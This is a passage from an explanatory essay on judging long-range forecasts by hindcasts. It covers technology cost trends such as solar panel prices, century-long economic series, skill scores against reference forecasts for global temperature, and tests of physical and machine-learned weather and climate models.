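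Finally, people tend to keep the methods that worked. If twenty useless methods each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. This problem affects Farmer and Lafond's choice of method to some extent. Before they adopted a random walk, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had fitted trend lines to nearly the same data. Farmer and Lafond knew how well those trend lines had forecast, so their data were not fully out-of-sample for choosing between trend lines and a random walk.

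### Many short records

Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test a long-range forecast on any one of them. Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled many short series in place of one long one, assuming that they all follow the same kind of process. They began with 66 technologies, including plastics, metals, transistors, wind turbines, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

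Farmer and Lafond had to put errors from such different technologies on one scale before pooling them. They divided each error by the technology's volatility, the typical amount by which its yearly changes in the logarithm of cost deviate from their average, estimated from the same five changes as the forecast. An error of 0.3 in the logarithm of cost, or about 35 percent, is large for polyethylene, whose volatility is about 0.06, but small for computer memory chips, whose volatility is 0.38. Dividing by volatility gives scaled errors of about 5 and 0.8, respectively.

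If costs follow a random walk with drift, the average squared error on this scale for a forecast h years ahead, made from m yearly changes, should grow in proportion to h + h²/m. With m = 5, this is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 2, because a volatility estimated from five changes is itself uncertain. The predicted squared error is then 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty.

The actual squared errors grew at about the predicted rate but were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting each year's change include a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. Their estimates of θ from the individual series averaged about 0.25, but choosing θ to match the hindcast errors gave 0.63. With that value, the model fitted the errors at nearly every horizon up to 20 years.

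This setting was tuned, as described above. Farmer and Lafond defend it on the grounds that they estimated only one number from more than 6,000 forecasts. They also checked whether the fit could be luck by simulating all 53 technologies, each with its own record length, rate of improvement and volatility, and running the same hindcasts on the artificial records. With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors departed from the predicted distribution by as much as the real ones in 16 to 21 percent of trials, so the real errors are consistent with the model. With θ = 0.25, this happened in about 1 percent of trials or fewer.

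There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, particularly at long horizons. A forecast 20 years ahead needs a record of at least 26 years, and only nine of the 53 technologies have one. Those nine supply 121 forecasts at that horizon, 54 of them for US milk prices, which have a 79-year record. At most 11 of the 121 could be chosen without overlap between the periods forecast for the same technology. Farmer and Lafond report that the results change little when every technology is given equal weight. This addresses the dominance of milk but not the shortage of long records.

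Even so, pooling helps determine whether costs follow a random walk or a straight line with noise, which is usually impossible with a single short record. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average across their whole collection, especially at short horizons.

### Time or production?

A hindcast can also compare explanations of why costs fall. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The difference matters for policy because a government can speed up the fall by paying for more production under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law.

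Nagy and colleagues hindcast six such laws on 62 technologies. Besides Moore's and Wright's, they tested a version of Wright's with a one-year delay, a law based on annual production alone, and two that combined variables. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. One of the combined laws, from the economist William Nordhaus, used time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The law was overfitted, meaning that the extra variable had helped it match accidents of the past.

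Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, the fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling that Wright's law predicts is also a fixed percentage fall per year, as Moore's law predicts. Solar production was doubling about every three years, so a fall of about 10 percent a year equals a fall of about 26 percent per doubling. If the doubling time lengthened to six years, Wright's law would predict a fall of only about 5 percent a year. After 20 years the cost would be 37 percent of its starting level, compared with 14 percent under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such slowdowns to tell the laws apart. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same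 direction and by similar amounts. Thousands of hindcasts are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if production growth changed.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues nevertheless chose Wright's law, because they wanted a model in which costs respond to effort. They applied a version with error ranges to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. In their hindcasts, most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 percent intervals. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but their intervals were wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

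These hindcasts used the amounts of equipment that people later installed. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess those amounts, and projections from energy models of the time were far too low. The hindcasts are a reasonable test of the relation between production and cost, but they overstate how accurate the method's forecasts would have been in 2010.

That also complicates Way and colleagues' most striking comparison. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made with the large energy and climate models that inform international policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the modelers had not meant these projections as forecasts, but errors all in one direction are still hard to excuse. A forecast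 published in 2010, without knowledge of later production, is better evidence for Wright's law. Way and colleagues found it far more accurate for 2020 than any of the model projections. But it is one forecast for one technology, and researchers choose solar power for this kind of study partly because it became so cheap.

### The solar forecast since 2013

Farmer and Lafond used their pooled results to turn the history of solar panel prices into a probability distribution. The middle of the distribution came from solar data alone: a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013, falling by 0.10 a year in logarithms. The other technologies supplied θ and the evidence that the error formula works. With yearly volatility s, the variance of the logarithm of the future price is

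s²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(h + h²/m) − 2θ].

When θ is zero, this reduces to the random-walk formula. For solar, s was 0.15 and m was 33. The median forecast for 2030 was about $0.15 a watt, with roughly a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more than they did in 2013.

The same numbers give a forecast for 2025, with a median of $0.25 and a 95 percent interval from $0.05 to $1.23, all in 2013 dollars. A solar industry report quoted by Human Progress puts the price at the end of 2025 at about $0.09 a watt, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is inside the interval, but the forecast gave only about a 5 percent chance of a price that low. With θ set to zero, the interval would have run from $0.075 to $0.81, and the actual price would have been just below it. Farmer and Lafond had tuned θ on past errors, and the wider interval it produced did better on this one new outcome.

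The comparison is inexact, because nobody has measured panel prices in one consistent way throughout. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources to cover 1975 to 2024, using Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 and European benchmark prices from 2010. The 2025 price may also be unusually low. The industry report attributes the steep falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports Chinese plans to cut production and fairly stable prices from 2025 into early 2026.

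The cost of solar electricity has followed a different path from the cost of panels, because it also includes installation, land and borrowing. Nagy and colleagues, using data up to 2009, forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 3.5 cents for 2025, with a range of about 1 to 11 cents. This range shows the expected size of the error, so it is narrower than a 95 percent interval would be. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA 2026) reports that electricity from new large solar plants cost 4.4 cents in 2025. Nagy and colleagues estimated that industrial systems produced electricity for about two-thirds of the household cost, so 4.4 cents at a large plant corresponds to about 6.6 cents at a house, or between 4 and 5 cents after adjusting for inflation since 2009.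 Electricity was therefore somewhat more expensive than the central forecast but well inside the range, while panels were much cheaper than their central forecast.

Way and colleagues' forecast is harder to judge so soon. Assuming the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, their 95 percent interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The cost was $43 in 2024, according to IRENA (2025), and $44 in 2025. The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), so Wright's law would have predicted a further fall. One flat year is weak evidence against a law that allows for yearly shocks, but IRENA attributes the leveling off to maturity and expects slower declines to 2035 than in the past.

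Way and colleagues saw no empirical support for a floor under solar costs, and noted that costs had already fallen below many of the floors that modelers had assumed. Gambhir, a researcher quoted by Quartz after a shortage raised the price of polysilicon, thought that material supplies could create such floors. Silver may be one such material, since the panels shipped in 2025 used about 21 percent of the world's supply, according to the industry report. A hindcast of earlier decades, when the industry was much smaller, provides little information about this supply constraint.

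### A century and a half of economic data

Economists have longer records than technology researchers, so they can test longer forecasts. Lunsford and West used 136 yearly series, most running from the 1870s to 2020, covering ten variables in 7 to 18 countries each. They fitted their models to the first 48 years and forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then repeated this, moving the end of the fitting period forward a year at a time, with both rolling and recursive samples.

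Lunsford and West sorted the variables by how long shocks last. Six are plausibly stationary, meaning they tend to return to a stable average. These are inflation, returns on shares, and growth in income per person, productivity, population and the money supply. The other four are plausibly non-stationary and can wander without returning to a fixed level. They are short-term and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates, and investment as a share of GDP.

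Lunsford and West tested six models. The simplest treats each year's value as independent of the last. In an AR(1) model, a fixed fraction of each deviation carries over to the next year, and in a random walk, all of it does. The other three models come from Müller and Watson, including the one that averages over unknown persistence. For every forecast, they calculated a 68 percent interval. The table gives the median coverage across series for four of the models, in percent.

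| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 50 | 42 | 13 | 9 |
| AR(1) | 70 | 66 | 55 | 40 |
| Müller–Watson, unknown persistence | 73 | 67 | 56 | 39 |
| Random walk | 95 | 98 | 70 | 72 |

No model does well in all four columns. The AR(1) and Müller–Watson models have about the right coverage for stationary variables, but their intervals miss too often for the others. The random walk's coverage is close to 68 percent for non-stationary variables, but its intervals are far too wide for stationary ones, with a median width at 10 years 6.6 times that of the independent-values model.

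The poor result for the model that assumes independent values matters for trends, because if a series' yearly growth is independent, its level follows a random walk with drift. At 10 years, the model did about as well as its rivals for growth in income and productivity, where one year's growth does little to predict the next. It did badly where changes persist, as in inflation, so its intervals for the future price level would have been too narrow.

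A model that misses too often can improve its coverage just by widening its intervals, so Lunsford and West also used the Winkler score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each miss. For a 68 percent interval, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better. For stationary variables, the AR(1) and Müller–Watson models had better coverage than the model that assumes independent values, and scored about the same. For non-stationary variables at 25 years, the random walk had the best coverage of the models in the table but scored slightly worse than AR(1) and Müller–Watson because its intervals were so wide.

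Coverage also varied widely around the medians. For non-stationary variables at 25 years, the middle half of the random walk's coverage rates ranged from 39 to 84 percent. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each series has room for at most four separate 25-year forecasts. A perfectly calibrated 68 percent interval would contain two or fewer of four independent outcomes 38 percent of the time. Lunsford and West didn't test 95 percent intervals because they had too few separate outcomes to measure how often rare misses occur.

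Lunsford and West grouped the variables using persistence estimates from the whole exercise, which a forecaster in 1918 could not have had. Classifying each series separately made no material difference to coverage, but this also relied on the full record. Their results therefore show which model suits which kind of variable, but someone with 48 years of data still has to work out which kind they have.

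An earlier version of Lunsford and West's study compared the best models' intervals with the ranges in the US Social Security Administration's projections. The two were similar for growth in income and productivity, but for inflation and long-term interest rates, the range between the agency's low-cost and high-cost scenarios was narrower than the models' intervals. Long hindcasts can therefore reveal overconfidence in a current forecast decades before the outcome is known, provided the coming decades resemble those in the test.

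### When many records count as few

Pooling works best when the records are alike and their errors independent. Neither condition holds fully in these studies.

Farmer and Lafond assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, which they call a "bold assumption." They let the rate of improvement and the volatility differ between technologies, but used the same θ, which governs how persistent shocks are, for all of them because the individual series were too short to estimate it separately. If shocks are more persistent in some technologies than in others, the pooled intervals will be too narrow for those technologies and too wide for the rest, even when average coverage is right. Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between cost laws. Knowing how predictable a technology is would therefore help someone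 forecasting it more than knowing the best law.

Shared shocks make a large collection of records worth much less than it appears. Suppose that N series have forecast errors of equal variance, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. For estimating the average error, they are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent series. With 53 technologies and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 8.5, and even an unlimited number of technologies could never be worth more than 10. Farmer and Lafond simulated each technology separately, so their test allows for overlap within a series but not for shocks that hit several at once. The danger is real in their data, because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, a category that includes metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, a year before an oil crisis that raised the cost of raw materials for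 plastics. Had the data continued for another decade, many of the forecasts might have failed together.

The seventeen countries Lunsford and West studied also shared shocks. The first forecasts cover the years after the First World War, and later ones run into the Depression, the Second World War and the inflation of the 1970s. Because the countries went through the same events, they do not provide seventeen separate tests of how well a model forecasts during such events. Countries with good records back to the 1870s are mostly rich today, so the results may not apply to poorer ones.

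The most serious weakness in the technology data is the shortage of failures. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excludes any technology that people abandoned sooner. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known that it would be removed, so the test relies on information that forecasters would not have had. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis after removing about half the technologies at random and got similar results, but removing technologies at random from a list of successes can't show how the missing failures would have changed the results. Even among the technologies they kept, progress was slower than forecast at horizons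 beyond 11 years, although they had few technologies to test this on.

Farmer and Lafond can reply that they were asking how improving technologies improve, and that their data include several whose trends broke. Way and colleagues likewise limit Wright's law to what they call a select group, and say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The restriction is reasonable for solar power, which had been getting cheaper for decades when they studied it. It is much less safe for a technology with only a few years of rapid progress, which could belong to either group. If a fifth of such technologies stall, as in Farmer and Lafond's original list, and the forecasts miss all of those, intervals that cover 95 percent of the successes cover only 76 percent of all the technologies.

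## What must a long-range forecast beat?

A hindcast yields an average error, such as 0.13 °C for forecasts of global temperature ten years ahead. Forecasters can't judge the method from that error alone, because the temperature in those years may have been easy or hard to forecast. They therefore compare the error with that of a reference forecast over the same dates. Whether the method looks good can depend on which reference they choose.

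### The skill score

The usual comparison is the skill score,

skill = 1 − E/E_ref,

where E is the average error of the forecast and E_ref is the average error of the reference. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

The UK Met Office's Decadal Prediction System (DePreSys) is a physical model that starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared its hindcasts with statistical methods. Its ten-year forecasts for 1992 to 2007 missed the global temperature by 0.127 °C on average. Repeating the starting year's temperature gave an average miss of 0.202 °C, so the skill of DePreSys against "no change" was 1 − 0.127/0.202, or 0.37. Holt's method, which estimates the recent trend and extends it, missed by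 0.088 °C on average, so the skill of the same DePreSys forecasts against Holt's method was 1 − 0.127/0.088, or −0.44.

A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat when a quantity is trending. Suppose a forecaster predicts a rise of F and the actual rise is A. The error of "no change" is A, and the forecaster's error is the difference between A and F, which is smaller whenever A is more than half of F. A forecast of 0.3 °C of warming therefore beats "no change" whether the world warms by 0.16 °C or by 0.9 °C. Positive skill against "no change" may show little more than that the forecaster got the direction right.

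### What each reference assumes

Simple reference forecasts differ mainly in how they treat the latest observation. Suppose a record contains 30 yearly temperatures, and the last year was 0.2 °C warmer than it would otherwise have been. The table shows how much that extra warmth raises each forecast for ten years later.

| Reference forecast | Suits a series that | Effect of the warm year |
|---|---|---|
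| No change | moves up or down at random and keeps each shock | 0.20 °C |
| Constant drift | keeps each shock and also has a steady average step | 0.27 °C |
| Long-run average | returns to a stable level | 0.01 °C |
| Fitted straight line | returns to a steady trend | 0.04 °C |

An extra 0.2 °C in the last year of the record raises the drift forecast by more than 0.2 °C, because it also increases the average yearly change. The average and the fitted line leave out most of the extra warmth, which is appropriate if the warmth is temporary, as after an El Niño, but not if it is permanent.

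A poorly chosen reference can make a forecast look skillful even when the forecast contains no information about the future. Suppose a series returns to a stable level, and each year's deviation from that level has variance σ². Far enough ahead, the deviations of the starting year and the target year are unrelated, so the squared error of a "no change" forecast averages 2σ². Always forecasting the long-run average gives an average squared error of σ², and so a skill of 0.5 relative to "no change".

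In *Long-term forecasting and evaluation* (2007), Granger and Jeon expected simple curves, particularly straight lines and exponentials, to dominate forecasts of trending quantities some thirty years ahead. They also warned that the curves' parameters will change at unknown dates, eventually making the forecasts unsatisfactory. A fitted curve that is hard to beat while its trend lasts can therefore become easy to beat once the trend changes.

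Forecasters can also use an established physical model as the reference. This is a demanding standard where the model has a long record of success, as in weather forecasting. For climate a decade or more ahead, researchers have mostly tested physical models against simple references instead.

### "No change" for global temperature

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, proposed "no change" as the reference forecast for global temperature. They pointed to Antarctic ice cores covering 800,000 years, which show large irregular swings and no obvious trend. They then used each year's value in the Met Office's global temperature record for 1850 to 2007 as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead. The 10,750 forecasts had an average error of 0.18 °C at 20 years and 0.24 °C at 50 years. They concluded that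 even a perfect forecast would help policymakers little, because "no change" was already so accurate.

They also tested a warming rate of 0.03 °C a year from a 1992 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. For the years 1992 to 2008, a forecast that started from the 1991 temperature and rose at this rate had a skill of only 0.02 against "no change". When they restarted both forecasts from each successive year, the skill rose to 0.16. On a satellite record, the two skills were −0.82 and 0.05. Because 17 years is short for a climate forecast, they then applied the same rate to the years 1851 to 1975. Its errors were 7.7 times those of "no change" overall, and 12.6 times for forecasts 91 to 100 years ahead.

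The test on 1851 to 1975 is the weakest part of Green and colleagues' case. The IPCC had projected future warming from rising emissions, and had not claimed that the world warmed at the same rate in the nineteenth century. Green and colleagues asked readers to imagine scientists in 1850 who noticed exponential growth in greenhouse gases and projected warming of 0.03 °C a year, or 3 °C by 1950. Nobody with a physical model would have made that forecast, because emissions can grow exponentially for decades and still be small, and warming depends on how much gas is in the air, not on the percentage growth rate of emissions.

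The low average errors of "no change" are also misleading, because the record since 1850 includes long periods with little warming. Fildes and Kourentzes found that its average error at 20 years ahead was 0.20 °C for 1958–2007, 0.27 °C for 1978–2007 and 0.39 °C for 2002–2007. These growing errors mattered to a policymaker in 2009, who needed to know how "no change" would perform over the next few decades. Having many forecasts does not correct for this, because 158 years of data contain only three separate 50-year periods.

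A reviewer of Green and colleagues' paper objected that climate forecasts concern decades, not single years. In response, they forecast that future decades would match the most recent one. The average error was 0.10 °C for the next decade, 0.20 °C five decades ahead and 0.35 °C ten decades ahead. They took these errors, which were smaller than those for single years, as further support for the no-change forecast. However, averaging over decades removes much of the yearly noise, so a larger share of the remaining error comes from the slow changes that a no-change forecast ignores.

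Green and colleagues rejected the objection that greenhouse gases had made the past a poor guide. They called the belief that "things have changed" common but invalid, and cited a bet that the economist Julian Simon won in 1990 against Paul Ehrlich, who had expected metal prices to rise. One bet about metals is weak evidence about the atmosphere. Fildes and Kourentzes argued that when forecasters expect a large outside change, a good record under past conditions is not enough, because the relation between emissions and temperature must also hold in conditions nobody has yet observed. That argument applies to a good record for "no change" forecasts as much as to one for a physical model.

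Green and colleagues' claim about policymakers also needs more support than a small error. Whether an error of 0.24 °C matters depends on how much harm each fraction of a degree does, and they said that they had not addressed the costs and benefits of warming. They were right, though, to demand that climate models beat simple forecasts on data not used to build the models. Fildes and Kourentzes agreed, although they thought "no change" was a weak reference for forecasts 10 to 20 years ahead.

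### The score in 2025

Green and colleagues forecast that every year for the rest of this century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008, but the forecast had failed by 2024, its sixteenth year. Fildes and Kourentzes give 2007 as 0.40 °C above the 1961–1990 average, and 2008 was cooler than 2007, so the upper limit of the forecast was less than 0.90 °C above that average. Osborn and Jones, in *Global Temperature Record*, put 2024 at 1.53 °C above the 1850–1900 average. To convert between the baselines, we can compare two figures for 2025. The Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis* puts that year at 1.05 °C above the 1961–1990 average, and the Met Office's *2025 continues series of world's three warmest years* puts it at 1.41 °C above the 1850–1900 average. The baselines therefore differ by 0.36 °C, which puts 2024 at 1.17 °C above the 1961–1990 average, outside the forecast range.

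The IPCC rate of 0.03 °C a year did much better than "no change". Starting from 2007, the last starting year in Green and colleagues' rolling test, the forecast for 2025 was off by 0.11 °C using the IPCC rate and by 0.65 °C using "no change". The IPCC rate was also closer starting from 1991. It implies a rise of 1.02 °C by 2025, so by the halfway rule, "no change" would have been closer only if 1991 had been more than 0.54 °C above the 1961–1990 average, and it was much cooler than that.

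Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts from 2007 for 2017 and 2027. Interpolating between those dates gives a 2025 forecast from each of their main methods. Two of these methods were neural networks, flexible statistical models that can fit curved relationships. One used only past temperatures, and the other also used carbon dioxide emissions. The autoregression predicted each yearly change in temperature from earlier changes.

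| Forecast from 2007 | Forecast for 2025 (°C above 1961–1990) | Error (°C) | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC rate, 0.03 °C a year | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Holt's method | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Holt's method with a fading trend | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Average of the statistical methods | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Autoregression | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
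| No change | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Neural network without emissions | 0.11 | 0.94 | −0.44 |

The network without emissions predicted cooling and came last. In 16 overlapping hindcasts for 1992–2007, its ten-year error had been 0.098 °C, less than half that of a "no change" forecast, but this record did not predict its later performance.

The comparison is flawed because the forecasts started from HadCRUT3, an older version of the temperature data, while the outcome comes from HadCRUT5. If 2007 were 0.2 °C warmer in the newer version and every forecast rose by the same amount, "no change" would be 0.45 °C too low, the IPCC rate would be 0.09 °C too high, and Holt's method would be almost exact. The order of the top two therefore depends on the data version, but "no change" fails with either one. It also fails regardless of which team measured 2025, since the Climatic Research Unit reports seven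 estimates that span only 0.2 °C. However, all the forecasts were judged against a single outcome, which fell within three exceptionally warm years and so favored the highest forecast.

### A physical model against statistical methods

Fildes and Kourentzes asked what DePreSys added to such simple methods, and whether they could add anything to it. The Met Office team had run DePreSys from starting dates between 1982 and the 2000s, each time feeding in four consecutive days of atmospheric and ocean observations and averaging several runs. The runs used the greenhouse gas levels later observed, but included volcanic eruptions only after they had happened. Fildes and Kourentzes refitted each statistical method at every starting date, using data from 1850 up to that date.

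At one to four years ahead, DePreSys was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.067 °C, compared with 0.084 °C for Holt's method and 0.116 °C for "no change". At ten years ahead, Holt's method and both neural networks beat DePreSys. Knowing the present state of the ocean probably helps most in the first few years.

To see whether combining forecasts would help, Fildes and Kourentzes checked whether each statistical forecast could explain the errors that DePreSys made at ten years. Holt's method explained some of these errors, reducing the typical size of the unexplained error by 18 percent, from 0.103 °C to 0.084 °C. They concluded that DePreSys had not captured the recent warming trend properly and that combining DePreSys with Holt's method would give better forecasts.

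The evidence for this is thin. Fildes and Kourentzes fitted the combination to the same 16 forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the 18 percent improvement was not tested out of sample. The ten-year forecasts for 1992 to 2007 also overlap, and together they cover only 25 years, enough for two separate decades. Of the eight statistical forecasts they tried, only Holt's method gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.014). If all eight were useless and independent, the chance of at least one result that good would be 11 percent. Fildes and Kourentzes acknowledged the shortage of forecasts and the danger of comparing many methods with one model.

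Choosing Holt's method as a reference also benefits from hindsight. Its skill against "no change" at ten years was 0.56 for 1992–2007, but only 0.12 for 1968–2007 and −0.21 for 1948–2007. A forecaster in the early 1980s, looking at the previous few decades, might reasonably have preferred "no change". Over the whole 60 years, the plain average of all the statistical methods had the smallest error. Such an average makes a better reference than the method that happened to do best in the latest period, although the average did poorly in 2025.

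Simple methods helped less in forecasting temperatures at individual places. Fildes and Kourentzes compared temperatures from six locations, including Athens, Khartoum and Manaus, with simulations from several climate models. At ten years ahead, the simulations' errors were 2.7 times those of "no change". The best statistical method improved on "no change" by only 10 percent, because local swings hid the trend. Unlike DePreSys, these simulations had not started from current observations, which put them at a disadvantage.

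A model that is mediocre at ten years may still be right about fifty, because internal variability can hide the forced response over a decade. Fildes and Kourentzes doubted that models with poor ten-year accuracy could do well over longer periods, but their own results are some evidence that they can. The neural network with emissions had no clear advantage over the simpler methods at ten years, but at 20 years it had the smallest error of any method for 1978–2007.

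### Probability forecasts from the record

Because a single forecast temperature doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, Suckling and Smith (2013) compared whole probability distributions in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models*. They used hindcasts from ENSEMBLES, a European project in which four physical models each made three ten-year runs from every starting date, with starting dates five years apart from 1960. After correcting for each model's average bias, they placed a bell curve around every simulated temperature to turn each set of runs into a probability distribution.

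The main reference forecast, called dynamic climatology, contains no physics. To forecast three years ahead, it adds each three-year change in the record separately to the current temperature, and the results form the forecast distribution. This is close to a random walk with drift, except that the shocks come from the record instead of a formula. A one-year forecast draws on 48 past changes, and a nine-year forecast on 40.

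Suckling and Smith scored each distribution by −log₂ p, where p is the probability density it gave to the temperature that occurred. This is a proper scoring rule, and each point, or bit, of difference between two scores is a factor of two in that density. Dynamic climatology beat a fixed distribution of past temperatures by about one bit at every horizon from one to ten years. None of the four physical models showed significant skill against dynamic climatology at any horizon, and dynamic climatology often gave the outcome up to 16 times the density that the models did.

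Dynamic climatology had an unfair advantage in the main test because the past changes it used included some from after the starting date. Suckling and Smith rebuilt it with earlier data only, and the results were similar or slightly better. They also tested a straight line fitted from 1950, which did worse. The physical models had an advantage too, because scientists had developed them with knowledge of the same decades, so their failure is more informative than a success would have been.

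Each physical model had at most nine starting dates, and excluding the decade being tested left as few as seven for fitting the bell curves. This small sample made the uncertainty ranges wide. Suckling and Smith recommended more runs and more frequent starting dates, because nobody can lengthen the observed record at will.

Suckling and Smith expected physical models to eventually outperform forecasts based on past changes, because a record of past changes is no guide to a climate unlike any it contains. In a 2012 conference abstract, *Do quantitative decadal forecasts from GCMs provide decision relevant skill?*, they had already warned that this expectation is not evidence that the models available then were good enough. A reviewer of the 2013 paper raised the possibility that dynamic climatology already captures everything about the next decade that can be forecast from imperfect observations.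 A single physical model that convincingly outperformed dynamic climatology would disprove this.

Kim, Webster and Curry (2012), in *Evaluation of short-term climate change prediction in multi-model CMIP5 decadal hindcasts*, examined seven other decadal systems of the time and found that most predicted too little warming, or even cooling, in the earlier decades and too much warming in recent ones. A constant bias correction cannot remove an error that changes sign. Suckling and other researchers later built an empirical model that beat a forecast of "no change" for annual averages up to ten years ahead, which gives newer physical systems a harder reference to beat. Modeling centers have since replaced the models in these early tests, so the results do not measure current decadal skill.

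### Machine-learned forecasts against physics

In weather forecasting, machine-learned models are competing with established physical models. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such machine-learned models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, on forecasts up to about four weeks ahead, although they were designed for forecasts of about ten days. Both models learn from past data how the atmosphere changes over six hours. To forecast further ahead, they use each forecast as the starting point for the next, so a 28-day forecast takes 112 steps.

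Little weather was available that the models had not been trained on, because GraphCast's training data run from 1979 to 2021 and FourCastNetV2's from 1979 to 2015. De Burgh-Day and colleagues therefore ran two hindcasts. The long one has 456 forecasts from 1981 to 2018, nearly all from years in the training data. The short one has 60 forecasts from January 2022 to June 2024, after both models' training data end.

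In the long hindcast, the machine-learned models were slightly more accurate in the first week than ACCESS-S2, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's physical model. By the third and fourth weeks, they were about as good as a single run of ACCESS-S2 but worse than the average of its nine runs. Averaging cancels much of the random weather in individual runs and keeps the part they share. How well machine learning compares at three weeks therefore depends on whether the reference is a single run or the nine-run average.

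The short hindcast showed that familiarity with the test years was not the only cause of this pattern. Outside their training period, the machine-learned models were still competitive with the physical model in the first week and close in skill to its single runs after that. Their skill relative to the physical model in forecasting the Southern Annular Mode, a north–south shift of the westerly winds around Antarctica, was also about the same as before. Even 60 forecasts would probably have shown a large loss of skill on unfamiliar years.

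Smaller differences were impossible to interpret. GraphCast was much worse in the short hindcast at forecasting the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms and winds that moves east and typically recurs every 30 to 60 days. This may be because it no longer had the benefit of having been trained on the test years, but the scoring method had also changed. In the long hindcast, the researchers measured each model's forecasts against that model's own average weather, which removes its systematic biases. The short hindcast covered only two and a half years, too few to calculate such an average, so they used observed averages for 1981 to 2018 instead. These don't remove GraphCast's wind biases, which are large in the region that matters most for the oscillation.

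The physical reference had changed as well. The short hindcast used GC5, a newer and more detailed model than the one in ACCESS-S2, because running GC5 over 38 years would have taken too much computing. The better model could explain why the physical forecasts improved relative to machine learning in the second week as easily as the loss of familiar data could. Running ACCESS-S2 over the short period too would have helped separate the two explanations.

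The short record limited the analysis of rare events most. Two and a half years contain only 15 to 30 cycles of the oscillation, which researchers divide into eight phases by location. GC5 produced no case that began in the first phase and stayed active for five days. There were too few events for de Burgh-Day and colleagues to repeat their analysis of the rainfall that accompanies each phase.

They present the paired hindcasts as a temporary workaround and recommend that developers keep more years out of training. However, the model can't learn from years saved for testing, and longer forecasts need longer test periods. Thirty months is long enough to test about 32 separate four-week forecasts, but too short to test even one ten-year forecast.

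## How can a physical model make up for missing decades of data?

When the observed record is too short to test a forecast, a physical model can simulate as many decades as there is computer time for, including future decades. Researchers use these simulated decades to test forecasting methods and, where real examples are scarce, to train them.

### A world with a known future

In a perfect-model experiment, researchers treat a simulation as if it were the real world. They run a climate model from 1850 to 2100, using measured changes in greenhouse gases and pollution for the past and an assumed path of emissions for the future. They then give the forecasting method only the simulated temperatures up to 2014 and the assumed emissions after that, and use it to forecast, say, the average temperature of the 2040s. They already have the simulated 2040s, so they can score the forecast immediately.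 They can also repeat the test with another run of the same model, in which El Niños come in different years, or with a model that warms more for the same emissions.

*GCMagicc v1* (2026) uses such experiments to set the error range for a forecast of the real climate. GCMagicc is an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of slower climate models. CMIP6 is a set of simulations that climate centers around the world ran to a common design. For each CMIP6 model, GCMagicc's developers trained a new copy of the emulator on that model's historical run alone, then compared the copy's forecast for the end of the century with the model's own. They used the spread of these errors as the error range. For middle and high emissions, it was at least as wide as the IPCC's.

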